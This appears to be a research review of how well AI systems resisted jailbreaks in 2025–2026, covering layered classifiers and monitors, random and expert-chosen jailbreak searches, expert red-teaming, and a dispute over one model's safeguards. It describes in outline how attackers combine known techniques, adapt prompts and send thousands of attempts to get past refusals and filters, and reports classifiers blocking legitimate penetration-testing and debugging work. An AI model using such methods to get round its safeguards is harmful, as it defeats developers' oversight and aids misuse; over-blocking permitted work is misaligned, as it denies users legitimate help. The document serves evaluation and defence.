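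Some of these zeros are doubtful, so the effect of size may be weaker than it looks. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often returned empty replies, which Jaiswal and colleagues counted as safe. They attribute these replies to a safety mechanism that acts before the model writes anything, but they ran this test without any filters, so a technical fault seems at least as likely. Mistral 7B's place among the safest models is especially surprising, since it readily wrote hate speech for both the ToxiLab researchers and Becker and colleagues.

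Luo and Gowda tested even smaller models and found that Qwen2.5 0.5B gave harmful replies more often than the 1.5B version. They used simple rule-based judges, so this too is only weak evidence that size has an effect.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. Researchers can use this to change how well a model performs without changing its weights, so comparing two reasoning settings avoids many of the problems of comparing two models.

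Evidence suggests that more reasoning makes models harder to attack. Panfilov and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that attacks succeeded less often when the target used more computation for reasoning. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks in conversation against Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model tested both ways. However, Panfilov and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks succeed more often when attackers use more computation to write them.

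Reasoning probably helps most when a model has learned what to reason about, as in deliberative alignment, which trains a model to compare a request with written safety rules. A model trained only to solve maths problems step by step is less likely to make that comparison, and its reasoning might even help it work out a disguised request. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which specialises in step-by-step reasoning, was vulnerable only once in Jaiswal and colleagues' jailbreak test but complied with 32 of the 94 prompts in their other test.

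A more capable model may give restricted answers less often, but when a jailbreak works, its answer is likely to be better. The loss of accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured shrank on four of their five benchmarks as models became more capable.

### Will human prompters become ineffective?

Panfilov and colleagues used their curves to forecast how well people who write prompts by hand will do against future models. A person's ability stays roughly the same while models improve, so the capability gap should keep moving in the models' favour. The researchers gave the human prompter an exam score of 0.898 and combined the curves for all the targets except the four early Llama models. They predicted that success rates would keep falling as models became more capable. The fall would come sooner if future models have safeguards as strong as those of the early Llama models.

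The exact rates in the forecast deserve little weight. The forecast uses $b = -0.79$, which means a person would succeed about 31% of the time against an equally capable model. But in the individual fits published for the same group of targets, the median $b$ is about 1.2, which would give a success rate of about 77%.

The forecast also assumes that an exam score is a good measure of someone's skill at getting past refusals. People can learn from one success and use the same idea on other requests, and the researchers acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a human tester might try. A person can also use an open model to write the prompts, in which case the prompter's ability rises whenever someone releases a better open model.

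The link between a model's ability and its resistance is much weaker in data from human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan AI in which people attacked AI agents. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

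This figure is far below the 0.83 that Panfilov and colleagues found, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the four models that fitted worst, and their targets ranged from models that barely beat guessing to some of the best available in early 2025. The human attackers may also still have been ahead of the models at this task. On the S-shaped curve, a target's ability makes little difference while the prompter is well ahead, so a weak correlation would be unsurprising.

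AISI found that more capable models tend to be slightly more resistant, but that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into safeguards. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that works on most restricted requests in a field, for every system they tested. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) credits the improvement to targeted investment in measures such as classifiers and extra training.

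These tests covered whole systems, including any filters, so the increase from minutes to hours doesn't measure the effect of refusal training alone. Greater ability can even make a system harder to protect. AISI gives the example of a model that understands a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

The forecast had not come true for every leading model by July 2026, when Timm and colleagues tested 500 prompts assembled with expert guidance. Hundreds worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four were their developers' flagship models, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain such a clear split.

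The two models with no universal jailbreaks are weak evidence for the forecast, because the experts had not tailored the prompts to any particular model and the test excluded methods that adapt to a model's replies. A persistent person could tailor prompts to one model and adapt them to its replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since been found for GPT-5.6 Sol and that it got the model to help with cyberattacks.

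## How well do deployed systems hold up in 2026?

Many of the results so far come from open models that researchers ran themselves, often with refusal training as the only defence. Most people use a hosted service, which may have several more defences. A prompt has to get past all of them, and someone whose request fails usually can't tell which one stopped it.

### How the layers work together

Developers call such layered safeguards defence in depth. One classifier checks the user's message before it reaches the model, the model itself may refuse, and another classifier can check the reply. While the model works, a monitor can also check its written reasoning or its activations for signs that it is about to produce restricted content.

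Timm and colleagues recommend combining these layers because each has different weaknesses. A text-only classifier may miss a disguised request. A monitor of the model's activations can be harder to evade because it uses the model's internal representation of what it is writing.

For a system with an input filter, a safety-tuned model and an output filter, the chance of a harmful reply is

$$P(I)\;P(M \mid I)\;P(O \mid I, M)$$

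Here $I$ means that the request passes the input filter, $M$ that the model complies, and $O$ that the reply passes the output filter. If the three probabilities are 10%, 5% and 10%, the chance of a harmful reply is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

These numbers are invented, and real layers may combine less effectively. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter may also make the model less likely to refuse, so $P(M \mid I)$ could be far above the model's usual compliance rate. Layers help most when they fail on different prompts. Adding layers can also block more harmless requests. If three layers each block a different 1% of harmless requests, the system blocks 3% of them.

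For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service rejected a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. The table averages the results for their two sets of requests:

| System | Biology | Chemistry | Cyberattacks | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
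| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 88% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four systems answered hardly any of these requests, but the reasons differed. Google's service blocked nearly all the biology requests before they reached Gemini. It let all the cyberattack requests through, so a later layer, probably the model's own refusals, must have stopped those. A blocked request is evidence about refusal training only if the tester knows which layer blocked it.

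Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It also examines whether refusals came from the service or the model. The index gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a system shouldn't be able to score well by blocking everything.

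### What a cautious filter costs

A developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company made that choice for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help.

In a companion post, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It wants its classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). It wants to allow benign uses, such as debugging. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of them.

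Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these a safety margin. When the margin is wide, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Rewording may be enough for a borderline request, but a dangerous one is much further from looking safe. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

This blocking mostly hinders people with legitimate work to do. Whether a penetration test is lawful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't establish either from the request. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy.

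After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. That is a large improvement, but only against one method. The company also says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It gives no figure for this increase, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the tradeoff is a good one.

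When the service blocks a request to Fable 5, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may still answer it. A tester who ignored the notice could mistake that answer for Fable 5's.

### Random and expert combinations of known techniques

The main part of FAR.AI's July 2026 study tested how well the four systems withstood jailbreak prompts. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These could form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 by hand.

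Running every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers first tested each one on eight requests in each of the five fields. Combinations that succeeded on at least half the requests in a field advanced to 24 more, and those that passed this second stage advanced to the field's full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

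| System | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Even on Grok, the weakest of the four, 937 of the 1,000 random combinations fell short. Someone who combines well-known tricks without knowing which ones help would therefore usually fail to find a reliable method. The expert, who left out techniques that tend to add nothing, succeeded with more than three-quarters of the combinations. Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but they compare total successes, and the expert had half as many combinations. The expert's success rate was about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini.

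The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random combinations, but more effectively. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a field, the average success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. On the other two systems, neither the random nor the expert combinations produced any universal jailbreaks.

A combination that fell short of the threshold may still have worked on some requests. One that succeeded on half the requests in every field would count as a failure here, although it would be useful to someone who wanted a single answer.

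The plain-request baseline was a poor predictor of these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only one plain request, but 249 universal jailbreaks across the two pools worked on Gemini and none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filters outside the model seem to have helped in biology, the only field where all four services blocked most plain requests. None of the random combinations was universal there on any of the systems. In chemistry, OpenAI's service blocked only 1% of plain requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks. Unless the input filter caught jailbreak prompts far more often than plain requests, the model's refusals or other later safeguards must have provided most of the protection in chemistry.

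A newer version of a system isn't necessarily safer in every field. The expert's pool included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields it included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

### How much the zeros prove

If a share $q$ of all combinations worked on a system, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-q)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%, so finding none rules out larger shares with 95% confidence, if the sample was representative. Since 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, the untested combinations could still include anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

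The judge also made the threshold harder to reach, because it missed 23.6% of the real successes in the human-labelled sample while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied evenly, a combination with a true success rate of $\alpha$ would have an expected reported rate of

$$0.764\,\alpha + 0.023\,(1-\alpha)$$

To reach 75%, $\alpha$ would have to be about 98%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a combination that always worked would average only about 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, the test probably missed some combinations that should have counted as universal.

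The published error rates may also be slightly too favourable. The miss rate was 28.5% before the researchers rechecked the 84 cases where the judge and the human labels disagreed. They didn't recheck the cases where the two agreed, so the review could only bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts. The 200 labelled replies from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real successes, so the judge's miss rate on such systems is unknown.

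Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate, so some of the replies counted as successes may contain instructions that wouldn't work. However, Zhu and colleagues measured only small losses of accuracy in the strongest models, which suggests that such errors don't provide much protection.

The study's most important limit is that it excluded adaptive methods, which revise a prompt in response to the target's replies. These methods take more resources to run, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. The zeros therefore measure resistance only to fixed prompts built from known techniques.

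### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the Grok result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested. The technical report counted a jailbreak if it worked in even one field. Most of those found by random search worked in only one, and none worked in biology on Grok 4.5.

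Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. In outline, the calculation is

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination}$$

with an adjustment for successful combinations that are near-copies of each other. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 on Grok and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, depending on the field and leaving out biology.

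The cost estimates depend a good deal on the method. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but its most expensive by the one-at-a-time estimate, at $206. The ranking of the models was more stable, with Grok cheapest and Gemini second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, calculated from a search that found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it by random search would cost at least that much. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects how far the researchers searched more than how strong each system is. An attacker with a better method might pay much less.

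### What persistent experts can do

Unlike FAR.AI, which used a random search, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) try to break one particular system and can adapt as they go. By late 2025 they had broken every system they tested, and AISI reports that the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The testers needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of a later system. They used a publicly known weakness on the earlier system and had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same.

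This progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and Davies says a biology jailbreak takes about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. According to AISI, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

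The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one unnamed system refused a dangerous request, testers used software to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. Few people who try to reword a request would make that many attempts.

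The pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6 contrast most directly with FAR.AI's zeros. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises OpenAI's system card, which reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before releasing the model. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after those fixes, and used fixed prompts. AI Frontiers later reported a universal jailbreak for the same model, which suggests that the fixes had not removed the underlying weakness.

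Claude Fable 5 may have been an exception, at least for a while. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak but expected someone to find one eventually.

Systems from late 2026 still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, where an attempt can be a whole conversation. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a service might close the account first.

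### Perfect refusals on plain requests

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is an extreme case of a system that refuses plain requests but fails under attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that it refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every field under three kinds of attack.

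The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare and needed little expertise. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Two of the three attacks relied on parts of the input that users can't edit in an ordinary chat window, so the results don't show what a typical user could achieve by rewording a message.

If the model answered at most 1% of plain requests, the attack, which succeeded 99.6% of the time, raised the log-odds of compliance by at least 10. The persuasive phrasing that Meincke and colleagues tested raised them by about 0.66, though on different models and milder requests. A model that strongly refuses a request can therefore keep refusing despite careful wording, yet comply when a prompt exploits a gap in its training.

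DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it can't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded, which may run without filters.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two commercial models went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

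Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases.

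Anthropic later identified the source as the report by Amazon's researchers. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Official statements contain much less information on the technical question. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes a post by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick also reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained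 its new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The public technical account therefore comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency directive, unless the officials who issued it used a different standard from the researchers.

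Much of the disagreement seems to be about standards. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on helping with cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic replies, in effect, that the bypass reached only the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the safeguards failed to block something they should have blocked, but the result may still have given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

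Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, posted what appeared to be restricted output from Fable 5. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic responded that some of the output came from elsewhere and that other examples contained only general public information. The article distinguishes getting past a model's conversational refusal from defeating an external classifier. Because safeguards can be layered in this way, a screenshot of a compliant reply can't show which of them, if any, the prompt had to overcome.

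### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic argued that governments and developers needed a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

The rating combines scores on four questions:

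- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain the method?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the rating is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional rating, which they can raise but not lower.

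In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. The Forum's criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft.

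A rating of this kind can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of how well safeguards work. If other models could do everything the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, as Anthropic maintains, their jailbreak would rate 0 no matter how easily it got past the classifiers. The rating also depends on someone judging what other tools can already do, and the public had little evidence about that besides Anthropic's own tests.
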